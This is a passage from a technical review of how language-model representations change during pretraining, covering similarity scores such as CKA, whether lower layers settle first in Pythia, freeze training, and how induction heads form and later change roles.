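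The same paper compares a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on random labels and one that was never trained. In the early layers, the random-label and untrained networks both had relatively high CKA with the first network, although the filters looked very different and were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. A low layer's CKA curve across checkpoints may therefore start high before the model has learned anything, so any plot used to claim that lower layers settle first needs to include the untrained model's score.

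### Checking the scores against function

Deleting components by hand is artificial, so Ding and colleagues also built a broader test. They collected models or layers that differ in known ways and took the most accurate one as a reference. For each of the others, they measured the accuracy gap from the reference and the distance from it under each similarity score. They then computed the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances, which is 1 if the score orders them the same way the accuracy gap does.

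| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |

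CKA is better than the other scores at detecting differences as coarse as layer depth, but worse at detecting differences in weaker directions. None of the scores is much use for detecting when similar-looking models behave differently on unusual inputs. Averaged over all the language tests, the three are close: 0.557 for CKA, 0.544 for PWCCA and 0.580 for Procrustes. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image models because they had fewer inputs than neurons.

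*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions. The other four check the scores against a known answer. For example, some models are trained on correct labels and others on scrambled ones, and a good score should rate models from the same group as more alike. Neither these tests nor those of Ding and colleagues compare checkpoints from different times in one training run, so the evidence that any of these scores is reliable across pretraining checkpoints is indirect.

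The closest thing to a checkpoint study examines training that continues after pretraining. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a 48-layer language model word inflection in seven languages, one after another, and compared three ways of storing the new knowledge. The first edits only a lookup table of vectors for short token sequences. The other two use LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the frozen ones. "Shared" LoRA keeps training one adapter throughout, while "merged" LoRA trains a new adapter for each language and merges it into the model. Wu ran mathematics and code problems, which were not part of the seven tasks, through the model before and after this training. Direct drift is the length of the change in the activations divided by their original length, pooled over all the problems.

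| Method | Maths: direct drift | Maths: CKA | Code: direct drift | Code: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26% | 0.627 | 15% | 0.986 |
| Merged LoRA | 64% | 0.127 | 35% | 0.913 |
| Shared LoRA | 97% | 0.366 | 39% | 0.896 |

On code, the two measures rank the methods identically. On mathematics, merged LoRA has by far the lowest CKA, but shared LoRA moved the activations 1.5 times as far. Wu's explanation is that CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, while the layer that turns activations into token scores was frozen and so responds to both. This explains how CKA can be high despite large drift, but not why merged LoRA's CKA is so low. Merged LoRA moved the problems unevenly (median 53%, 95th percentile 114%), while shared LoRA moved nearly all of them by a similar amount (98% and 105%). Given what Davari and colleagues proved about shifted subsets, uneven movement could well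 have lowered CKA. The mathematics scores also rest on only 128 activation vectors and one training seed, so they may be quite noisy.

Neither column tracks performance. Shared LoRA moved the mathematics activations most and also lowered the model's loss on the reference answers most, by 0.10. Forgetting of the inflection tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with direct drift, but only when Wu measured drift on those tasks' own inputs, starting from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned the tasks.

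Whether a score should ignore rotation depends on whether the parts that use the layer's output can adapt to it. In Wu's experiment the output layer was fixed, so rotation mattered. In pretraining, the later layers keep learning and can rotate along with their input, which favors using CKA over direct drift. But a probe or steering vector from an earlier checkpoint is fixed, like Wu's output layer, so rotation matters when it is reused.

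### The case for CKA

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA, since many applications may never encounter the transformations they constructed. They advise caution mainly where nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with downloaded models, and they recommend reporting several measures together. This concern applies less to checkpoints from a documented open run. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* bases its defence of CKA on the layer-matching test with different seeds, but mean CCA did best on that test for translation models.

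There is also evidence that some other similarity measures give results close to CKA's. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Linear CKA agreed closely with a version of CKA that emphasises near neighbours and with representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience. They also found that 10,000 varied images were enough for a stable estimate on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. For text, 10,000 token positions from a handful of documents would give a much less reliable estimate, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

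In their results, however, pairs of models with very high or very low similarity scored about the same from one dataset to the next, while scores for pairs in the middle varied most. This is a problem for checkpoint curves because a layer's similarity passes through that middle range as it rises to 1, and researchers usually want to know when the rise happens.

### What a credible comparison needs

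The first step is to compare the score with a chance baseline. Gröger and colleagues propose a baseline that works for any score. Their method shuffles the rows of *Y*, so that activation vectors in *X* are paired with the wrong inputs, and computes the score again. With 199 shuffles plus the real score there are 200 values, and the 190th smallest is the threshold *τ* at the 5% level. Calibration sets scores below *τ* to 0 and rescales those above it so that the maximum stays 1. With *τ* = 0.17, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or about 0.16. For token activations, shuffling whole documents is safer.

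If a researcher reports the best match among many layers, each shuffle used to estimate chance similarity has to include the same search. Two 32-layer checkpoints have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above their average. This applies to studies that search for the layer a representation has moved to.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even across text and images. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed the upward trend in global scores such as CKA, although agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. Kornblith and colleagues had reported that CKA between image networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and width alone could produce some of that rise.

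Two checkpoints of one run are almost certainly related, so a similarity score above chance is weak evidence that little has changed between them. A noise ceiling is a more informative comparison. Computing the score on two separate samples of text shows how much of a difference is measurement error, and comparing the finished models of two seeds shows how far apart two equally good runs end up. For example, suppose a layer at 5% of training scores 0.90 against its final state. If two finished seeds score 0.80 with each other, the layer is already closer to its own end point than a second full run would be. If they score 0.97, the layer differs from its final state by more than the two seeds differ from each other. Training second seeds of large models is expensive, and the Pythia models trained with and without near-duplicate documents are only a rough substitute, because comparing them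 mixes the effect of the data with the effect of chance.

A second score protects against errors peculiar to the first, provided the two fail in different ways, so CKA with Procrustes is a better pair than SVCCA with PWCCA. A functional test is also required, such as a probe, the loss on relevant text or an ablation. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the output layer alone accounts for the gap. A functional test can therefore reveal a change that both scores missed.

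Coarse conclusions about training hold up best under these checks. Layers at different depths differ in ways that matter, and CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes all track that difference. If a layer's CKA with its final state is high on several kinds of text, and above both the untrained score and the ceiling from a second seed, the layer has probably settled in its strongest directions. CKA alone cannot show that it has stopped learning, because a hundred weak directions can appear or disappear while changing the score only in the third decimal place. Similarly, if CCA shows many weak directions still changing after performance has levelled off, the layer is not necessarily still developing. Those changes may be noise, and only a probe or an ablation can test whether the model uses them.

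## Whether lower layers settle first

If layers near the input settle before layers near the output (bottom-up convergence), structure that forms early should survive best in a model's lowest layers. Studies of image classifiers, recurrent networks and transformers have all found some version of this order. They disagree much more about when the lower layers stop changing, which matters more for persistence than the order does.

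### Image classifiers and recurrent networks

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a residual network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The residual network's layers add their outputs to a running sum, as a transformer's do. During training, they used SVCCA to compare every layer with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, layers nearer the input matched their finished versions sooner, except at the very top.

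Morcos and colleagues found the same order a year later in small LSTM language models, which process text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. With PWCCA, lower layers settled first on both text collections they used, and also in a deeper network. In the deeper network, however, the result changed noticeably when they took the plain mean of the CCA correlations instead. The order may therefore mostly describe a layer's strongest directions, which PWCCA weights more heavily.

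Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained DenseNet-121, another image classifier, and measured the same run in two ways. They scored each block of layers against its final state with linear CKA. They also built a graph for each block by linking every image to the few others whose activation vectors best reconstruct its own, then compared the graphs. Shallower blocks settled earlier on both measures, but linear CKA gave a cleaner order and much earlier settling times than the graphs.

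The learning rate also affected when layers settled. Saini and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data and cut the learning rate to a fifth every 30 passes. At each cut, the layers jumped towards their final state, and the deeper layers jumped further. A layer may therefore appear to settle partly because its updates have become smaller.

### Freeze training

If lower layers settle first, updating them until the end of the run wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues proposed freeze training, which stops updating layers one at a time from the bottom, freezing layer *l* of an *L*-layer network after a fraction *l*/*L* of the run. For the residual network, they froze whole blocks of layers on a similar schedule.

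Freezing the bottom *k* layers saves computation in the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, starting at the output and moving down. The pass can then stop at layer *k* + 1. The frozen layers still have to process every input, because the upper layers need their output. Freezing the top layers first would save much less, since the backward pass would still have to go through them to reach the layers below.

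In a network with 12 layers that each need the same amount of computation, this timetable skips about 46% of the layer updates. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so total computation falls by about 30%. On CIFAR-10, freezing also seemed to improve accuracy on new images, in curves averaged over ten runs. Raghu and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer.

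That benefit may not carry over to language models. Early stopping helps when a network trains on the same examples many times and starts to memorise them. Pythia models see their training text about once, or about one and a half times if near-duplicates were removed from it, so freezing has less memorisation to prevent.

A fixed timetable could also freeze a layer too soon. A more flexible rule would decide when to freeze each layer, but it could not use similarity to the final state, which does not exist until training ends. It would have to rely on how much the layer has changed recently, which misses slow drift. The DenseNet results also show that a layer that appears stable can change abruptly at the next learning-rate cut.

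### The order in Pythia

In *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery tested the claim on five Pythia transformers with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the last batch of training text through each checkpoint and recorded what every layer's attention heads and MLP added to the residual stream. Then they used linear CKA to compare these additions with those of the final checkpoint.

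Earlier layers approached their final state faster at every model size. By 20% of the run, or about 60 billion tokens, the average CKA in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention. In the 70M and 160M models it was around 0.5. The larger models had higher averages mainly because more of their later layers settled early. In the smaller models, many layers reached their final state only towards the end.

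*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reports less stability in Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M. Its method builds a dictionary for each layer from the model's own activation vectors. It goes through a fixed text and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, it adds that activation to the dictionary and labels it with the token and text it came from. Because the text is fixed, labels can be compared across checkpoints. The similarity score for two checkpoints is the number of labels their dictionaries share divided by the number that appear in either.

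Only the first two layers converged, reaching a score of 1 against the final checkpoint during the last third of training. The score at the second-to-last measurement was lower for each successive layer. Two layers are a third of the six layers in Pythia 70M but only a twelfth of the 24 in Pythia 410M. Freeze training's schedule would have stopped updates to the first two layers of the 410M model after 4% and 8% of the run, long before their dictionaries stopped changing.

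These results conflict less than they seem to. The dictionary study covers only small models, which Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found slow to settle. Its score is also strict. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries each that share 900 score 900/1,100, or 0.82. Dictionaries pooled over all layers of two GPT-2 models of the same size, trained from different seeds, score 0.56 to 0.59. A Pythia layer whose score never reaches 1 may still be much closer to its own final state than to another run's.

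The first two layers may have stopped changing in the last third of training partly because the learning rate was low by then. Pythia uses a cosine schedule, which brings the rate down to between a quarter and a third of its peak by two-thirds of the way through training.

Measuring the residual stream itself, rather than what each layer adds to it, can make lower layers appear to settle first even when all layers settle at the same rate. Suppose the token vectors have settled and contribute one unit of variance, each layer adds an independent unit, and 20% of each layer's addition has yet to settle. The unsettled share is then 0.2/2, or 10%, after layer 1 and 2.4/13, or 18%, after layer 12. The lower layer looks more settled only because the stable token vectors make up more of the total. Diehl Martinez and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each layer's additions separately, which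 strengthens their evidence for a bottom-up order.

### Settling first and settling early

A layer can settle before all the others and still change for most of the run. A layer's settling time here is the earliest point after which its similarity to its final state stays above a threshold. If layer A's similarity rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 over training and layer B's rises linearly from 0 to 1, A settles first at any threshold between 0 and 1, but it keeps changing until the end of training.

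| Threshold | Layer A settles after | Layer B settles after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% of the run | 60% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 95% |

Layer A settles first at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.6 it settles early, but at 0.95 it keeps changing for 90% of the run. Raising the threshold also shrinks the gap between the layers from 40 percentage points to 5, so a strict threshold can make the order look unimportant.

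The Pythia studies use very different thresholds. In one analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues count a layer as converging early if its CKA reaches 0.45 within the first 10% of training. The dictionary study requires a score of 1. The 2024 abstract says that nearly all layers in larger models "stabilise early in training", within the first 20%, but the averages at that point are 0.7 and 0.8. In the earlier two-neuron example, tripling the strength of one of two equal directions gave a CKA of 0.78. So a layer can score at that level even after large changes in strong directions.

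On this evidence, lower layers in Pythia approach their final form earlier than higher layers, and in the larger models most layers roughly reach that form within the first fifth of training. Only the bottom two layers of the small models nearly stop changing before training ends, and they do so late.

### Geometry phases at every depth

The shape of a layer's representation changes on a different pattern. Li and colleagues measured the collapse, expansion and later contraction of a layer's effective dimensions with a score called RankMe:

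RankMe = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of variance along the layer's *i*-th main direction. Two directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38.

The three phases are called warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. Warmup coincides with the rise in the learning rate, and early checkpoints produce repetitive text. In the entropy-seeking phase, the number of effective dimensions grows two- to threefold. In the compression-seeking phase, variance concentrates in the dominant directions again. OLMo-2 7B shows signs of further expansion and compression at the end of its run. Middle layers went through the same three phases as the last layer.

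This is compatible with bottom-up convergence, because RankMe does not directly measure convergence. A layer can keep the same RankMe while it replaces every direction it uses. A change in RankMe does show that the layer has changed, since a CKA of exactly 1 requires the same variance shares at both checkpoints. A layer whose shares are still shifting has therefore not fully reached its final state.

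Li and colleagues also tested how much a layer's weaker directions matter, using SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they kept only the ten strongest directions, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia 1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo-2 7B. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9% and 96.6%. A layer's CKA curve mostly reflects the strongest directions, so it can flatten while directions that this task depends on are still changing.

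### Studies that find a different order

*Layer by Layer* (2025), one of several recent studies that complicate the simple bottom-up order, followed Pythia checkpoints with measures of representation quality, including how spread out the token vectors within a prompt are and how sharply the path from one vector to the next bends. The earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, which fits bottom-up convergence. The middle layers changed the most, as their vectors became steadily less spread out and the path smoother. These measures track how much the layers changed, not when they stopped changing, so they do not show whether the middle layers settle before or after the top ones.

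Other changes happen at all layers at once. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tracked a concept score, based on changes in the model's output probabilities, at several layers. In three Pythia models, the score tended to rise over training at every sampled layer. In EuroBERT-210M, two of the three main versions of the score tended to fall at every sampled layer.

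*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from 5 billion tokens to the released model, on questions about people mentioned earlier in the prompt. At 5 billion tokens, the model represented a question by the person it named. Early in pretraining, it switched to representing the question by the order in which the prompt had mentioned the people, before it could use that information to answer. The profile of the representation across layers settled only late. A similarity curve for one layer would mix the change in what the model represented with the change in where it was represented.

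Results from one model family also may not hold for another. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, measured how far apart a model's activations are for knowledge questions and reasoning questions, relative to the spread within each group, averaged over all layers. Over training, this average fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo 3 7B's residual stream and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus 8B's, while accuracy on both kinds of question improved in both models. These opposite trends are a reason to be careful about applying the Pythia results to newer models, although the average does not measure convergence.

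### Why lower layers might lead

The most common explanation is that an upper layer depends on the lower layers' output, so it cannot settle while that output keeps changing. The same order appears in convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, which fits this explanation. The exception at the top of Raghu and colleagues' networks does not fit, because the top layer would settle last if dependence were the only cause. Being next to the correct labels, which stay fixed throughout training, may help the top layers settle. Dependence should be weaker in a transformer, where the residual stream carries the token vectors directly to every layer.

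Freeze training comes closest to testing whether changes in the upper layers depend on changes in the lower ones, because it stops updating the lower layers while the upper layers continue to train. If the upper layers change mainly because their input does, they should settle sooner after a freeze. Raghu and colleagues report how freeze training affects accuracy, which does not show whether the upper layers settle sooner.

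A second explanation is that training picks up simple structure first and lower layers handle most of it. *Layer by Layer* connects its results to the "detokenization" hypothesis, which holds that the earliest layers mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation and then stay nearly fixed. Conjecture's finding that letters and digits group early in Pythia's token vectors also fits this explanation.

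Li and colleagues provide evidence about what the whole model learns first. The agreement between Pythia's predictions and simple counts of short phrases in the training data peaked late in the expansion phase, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly afterwards. They also showed mathematically that a small linear model learns frequent tokens before rare ones. That model has only one layer of features, so the result doesn't explain why the structure learned first would end up near the input. If lower layers finished learning simple structure early, one might expect their geometry phases to come before those of the upper layers, but Li and colleagues emphasise how similar the phases are across depth.

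A third possibility is that gradients, which determine how each weight changes, differ in size between layers. The jumps at DenseNet's learning-rate cuts show that the size of updates affects when a layer settles, but those cuts apply to all layers equally. Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied a related property, the number of directions that a layer's gradients span. They labelled each layer by whether it converged early and whether its gradients spanned many directions, then measured how well the two labels agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

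Agreement fell from 1.00 in Pythia 70M to 0.52 in the 2.8B model for attention, and from 1.00 to 0.18 for MLPs. The perfect scores come from a model with only six layers, and the link is weakest in the model that settles fastest. Settling may also change the gradients, rather than the reverse, since layers in the 2.8B model that had already settled had gradients spanning fewer directions. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the relationship purely correlational and propose raising the rank of a layer's weights to see whether the layer then converges faster.

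## How induction heads form and what they later become

A similarity curve describes a whole layer, so it can't show whether a particular mechanism lasts. To test that, researchers need a circuit they can recognise at every checkpoint. The most studied example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Induction heads form early and suddenly in language models with two or more layers, but many of the heads that perform induction at first have a different role by the end of pretraining.

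### Two heads that complete a pattern

At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and every earlier one, then converts these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It uses the weights to add a mix of information from those positions to the current one.

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, B is a good guess for the next token because it followed A last time. Two heads produce this guess. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The second, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query at position 4 matches keys that contain "preceded by A".

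| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the query at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the attention. The induction head copies the token there, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

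An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the vector at position 2 initially contains B but not A. With two layers, the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with nonsense text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens and repeat the sequence once. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average over 1,000 such sequences is the head's induction score, which runs from 0 to 1. Other papers call it the prefix-matching score.

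### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses context well predicts the later token better. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of the run. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Models of very different sizes reached roughly the same value, except for one-layer models, which never acquired much in-context learning.

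Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a small bump in the loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. The team also compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", since the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

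Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. The first let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, so that a token's key could include the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than they otherwise did. The second removed induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all of their in-context learning from the start of the change to the end of training.

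For large models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations, and in some cases only 15 checkpoints per run. They also considered that a more general ability, such as combining layers through the residual stream, might have caused both changes. Most importantly for persistence, they consider the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning stronger at the moment of the change than at the end of training. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so maintaining a gap of 0.4 nats probably gets harder, and other mechanisms may begin to produce some of the in-context learning while the score stays the same.

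### What sets the timing

Published dates for the change range from 64 million tokens to a few billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of this spread comes from how developers set up the run. The number of training steps before induction heads emerge is approximately

*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

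where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in a sequence. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Direct measurements are consistent with this. In Pythia 1B, no head passed a strict induction test at step 512, but at least one passed easily at step 1,000.

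Induction heads also form only if copying helps predict the training text. When Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, no matter how often tokens repeated. On natural text, the heads did not form when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer.

A mathematical account comes from a much simpler setting. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer attention-only network that reads a list of item-label pairs and then has to give the label of one item. They proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can only move the weights within a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the size of the network. In practice, just three of those 19 numbers grew large:

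- The first makes each label attend to the item before it.
- The second makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
- The third copies that label to the output.

Training only these three numbers and fixing the rest at zero produced an induction head slightly sooner than before. The three always emerge in the same order. Since each is of little use without the others, it makes sense that the loss stays flat for a while and then drops quickly.

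Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time to emergence in the item-label task grows with the square of the context length. In language models, however, longer sequences make induction heads form earlier, at least in training steps. This is probably because longer natural texts contain more repeated pairs to learn from, while a longer list in the item-label task only adds wrong answers to a single question.

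### Heads that specialise at different times

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a simplified copying benchmark, previous-token heads and induction heads appear together, just as the loss drops. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found that the two kinds of head emerge one after the other in a two-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary text. The model learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer stock phrases, and then developed previous-token heads followed by induction heads.

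The refined local learning coefficient measures how complex a head is. To estimate it, the researchers keep the rest of the network fixed, sample many small changes to the head's weights and record the average rise in loss. If many changes barely affect the loss, the weights don't need to be precise and the coefficient is low. Early in training, all the heads had similar coefficients. The coefficients later separated into groups that matched what the heads did, with induction heads low and heads that memorise phrases high. The estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training, so the order of the heads is more reliable than the values.

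The model's two induction heads finished with almost the same coefficient on general text. On program code, one had a much higher coefficient than the other, and ablating it mainly hurt predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at a different time for each head.

At step 8,500, some heads that later became previous-token or induction heads helped predict simple stock phrases, so some induction heads are repurposed from an earlier role. Several first-layer heads changed similarly, losing some of their memorised phrases as they began to pass information to second-layer heads that match brackets.

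### From copying tokens to carrying a task

Induction heads copy tokens, but a prompt can also demonstrate a task. After "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", a good model answers "dry", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Earlier research found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

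Yin and Steinhardt identify such heads in three steps:

1. They run a model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten worked examples and one question, and average the head's output over the prompts.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

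This rise, averaged over tasks, is the head's function-vector score. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 on a shuffled prompt and 0.20 after the replacement, the score on that prompt is 0.15.

They computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and shared 5 to 15% in the rest. Yet the scores were related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score.

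In the seven Pythia models, tracked across eight checkpoints, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Function-vector heads emerged at about step 16,000, or 11%, and strengthened gradually until the end. Many of the heads that finished as strong function-vector heads had early induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose.

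The reverse did not happen, as none of the final induction heads had a high function-vector score at any checkpoint. This is partly because there were few function-vector heads before step 16,000, so a head had little opportunity to start as one and later become an induction head.

Ablation shows that the change of role affects behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy on tasks shown in the prompt about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent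 conflict between the papers arises because the two measures test different abilities.

### Precursors or mixtures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the heads that change. One is that induction is a stepping stone, a simple way for the model to use its context that the more effective function-vector mechanism later replaces in some heads. This fits the timing and the one-way pattern, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

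Alternatively, the heads may still perform induction alongside something else, and their scores may have fallen only because they came to spread their attention over more positions. If so, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but ablating them still does considerable damage. Suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would test the first explanation more directly.

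### What became of the first induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt selected heads by their final scores, so their curves would omit any head that was strong at induction early in training but ended up with neither role. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, avoids this problem by retesting every head at each checkpoint of three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, an OLMo variant that sends each token through 8 of 64 parallel MLPs.

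Xu counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to others. In Pythia 1B, five heads passed at about 6 billion tokens and three at the end of training, but only two passed at both points. The overlap is two out of six distinct heads, or 0.33. It was also 0.33 in OLMo 1B, where new heads passed and none dropped out, and 0.29 in OLMoE. With so few heads, a single one changes the overlap a lot, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

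Many of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Sinks become common in these models. In OLMo 1B, their share of all heads rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, long after induction heads had formed. Other heads that dropped out became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Xu set the output of these heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on a synthetic induction task.

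| Head or group | Induction strength, early → final | Final role | Change in accuracy when ablated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, layer 4 head 4 | 172× → 182× | Induction | −3.8 points, ablated with the two other final induction heads |
| Pythia 1B, three heads that dropped out | up to 164× → about 50× or less | Attention sinks | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, layer 10 head 2 | 59× → 20× | Attention sink | −0.3 points |
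| OLMoE, layer 6 head 1 | 156× → 1× | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 points |

The duplicate-token head still helps because finding the previous occurrence of a token is one step in induction. Judged by its attention score alone, it would appear to have left the circuit. The three Pythia heads, by contrast, had stopped contributing. Removing them at about 6 billion tokens lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it.

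These heads may do more than act as attention sinks, however. Xu classified them by their attention on random tokens and did not compute function-vector scores. A head that attends to the first token of a random sequence could still encode the task when the prompt contains worked examples. Some heads that seem to have stopped doing induction could therefore be the kind that Yin and Steinhardt saw change roles.

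Xu concludes that the induction ability is stable while the heads behind it change, but performance on random tokens seems to have declined. Accuracy on the synthetic task was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training, though it must have been at least 10% earlier in Pythia's training, when removing three heads lowered it by 10.2 points. In small controlled tasks, long training can weaken in-context learning much more. Xu's models probably did not lose induction on ordinary text, where Olsson and colleagues found a constant benefit from context. Xu studied only one training run of each model, so which heads change role is probably partly a matter of chance.

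Sometimes one head weakens as another takes over. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, some induction heads in Pythia 160M became much weaker while others became stronger. In the much smaller Pythia 14M, the heads changed less and mostly in the same direction. Attention heads can also take on new roles late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text, at 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2. The count stayed at about 100 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, about halfway through the run, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

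### Copying heads into new layers

The clearest case of early induction heads surviving comes from an unusual training method. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) started with a four-layer network and repeatedly duplicated four layers until it had 36. The copies then trained independently. At the end of training, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original network. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that already had high induction scores before the first duplication.

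A copied head starts out doing induction but may not continue. Most of the strongest final heads kept doing induction through later training, although one of the two original heads fell out of the top twelve while three of its copies stayed in. Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads.

The same study partly answers Yin and Steinhardt's open question of what the remaining induction heads do in a finished model. Kapl and colleagues ablated heads in the grown model, an ordinary 36-layer model and a model that reuses some of its layers. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for tasks shown in the prompt, and induction heads mattered more for the drop in loss between early and late tokens. Removing the 9% of heads with the highest induction scores did more damage as the text got longer, whereas the damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off.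 Function-vector heads remained more important throughout the 4,096-token context in the ordinary model, but induction heads eventually overtook them in the other two.

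## Why a learned strategy can fade

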